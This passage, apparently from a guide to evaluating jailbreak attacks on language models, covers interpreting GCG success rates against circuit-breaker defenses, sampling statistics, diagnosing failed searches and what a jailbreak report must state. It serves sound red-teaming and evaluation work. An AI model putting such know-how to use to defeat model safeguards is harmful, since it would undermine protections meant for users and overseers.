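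A failed search shows only that the method found nothing with this score and budget. GCG with the standard opening succeeded on 2% of requests against Llama 3 with circuit breakers. Geisler and colleagues reached 48% on the same model with a better opening and judged responses. The 2% was mostly a result of the objective, but on its own it could have been mistaken for evidence of a strong defense.

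Sampling many responses to one prompt gives a firmer result, but only for that prompt, and another prompt might elicit the behavior every time. If none of 300 independent responses shows the behavior, its rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

A researcher can learn more from a failed search by running the same search on a model known to be vulnerable, such as the version before a defense was added. If the search fails there too, it is too weak to test the defense. If it succeeds, the defense has at least made this search harder. Plotting the best result against the number of steps also helps, because a curve that is still rising at the end suggests that the budget was too small. After these checks, the most useful step is to try a different score.

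### What a report must state

A success rate is hard to interpret unless the report also states:

- what counted as a success, with examples of borderline responses
- which requests the test used and whether answering them would really be harmful (Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten "political activities" requests in a published test clearly violated the OpenAI policy in question)
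- how many responses each request received, and whether one success among them was enough
- the decoding settings, response length, system prompt and chat format
- the score, the search method, its budget and the rule for choosing the final prompt
- the judge, its cutoff, and its hit and false-alarm rates for each model and attack
- whether the same judge, or a model trained on its verdicts, also guided the search
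- what repeated sampling of the unaltered request achieved with the same number of responses
- how much the result varied between runs

Reporting success rates for both one attempt and many makes it easier to compare studies. The rate for many attempts can be estimated from a smaller test. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes SABER, a method that estimates success over 1,000 attempts from about 100 samples by fitting a beta distribution.
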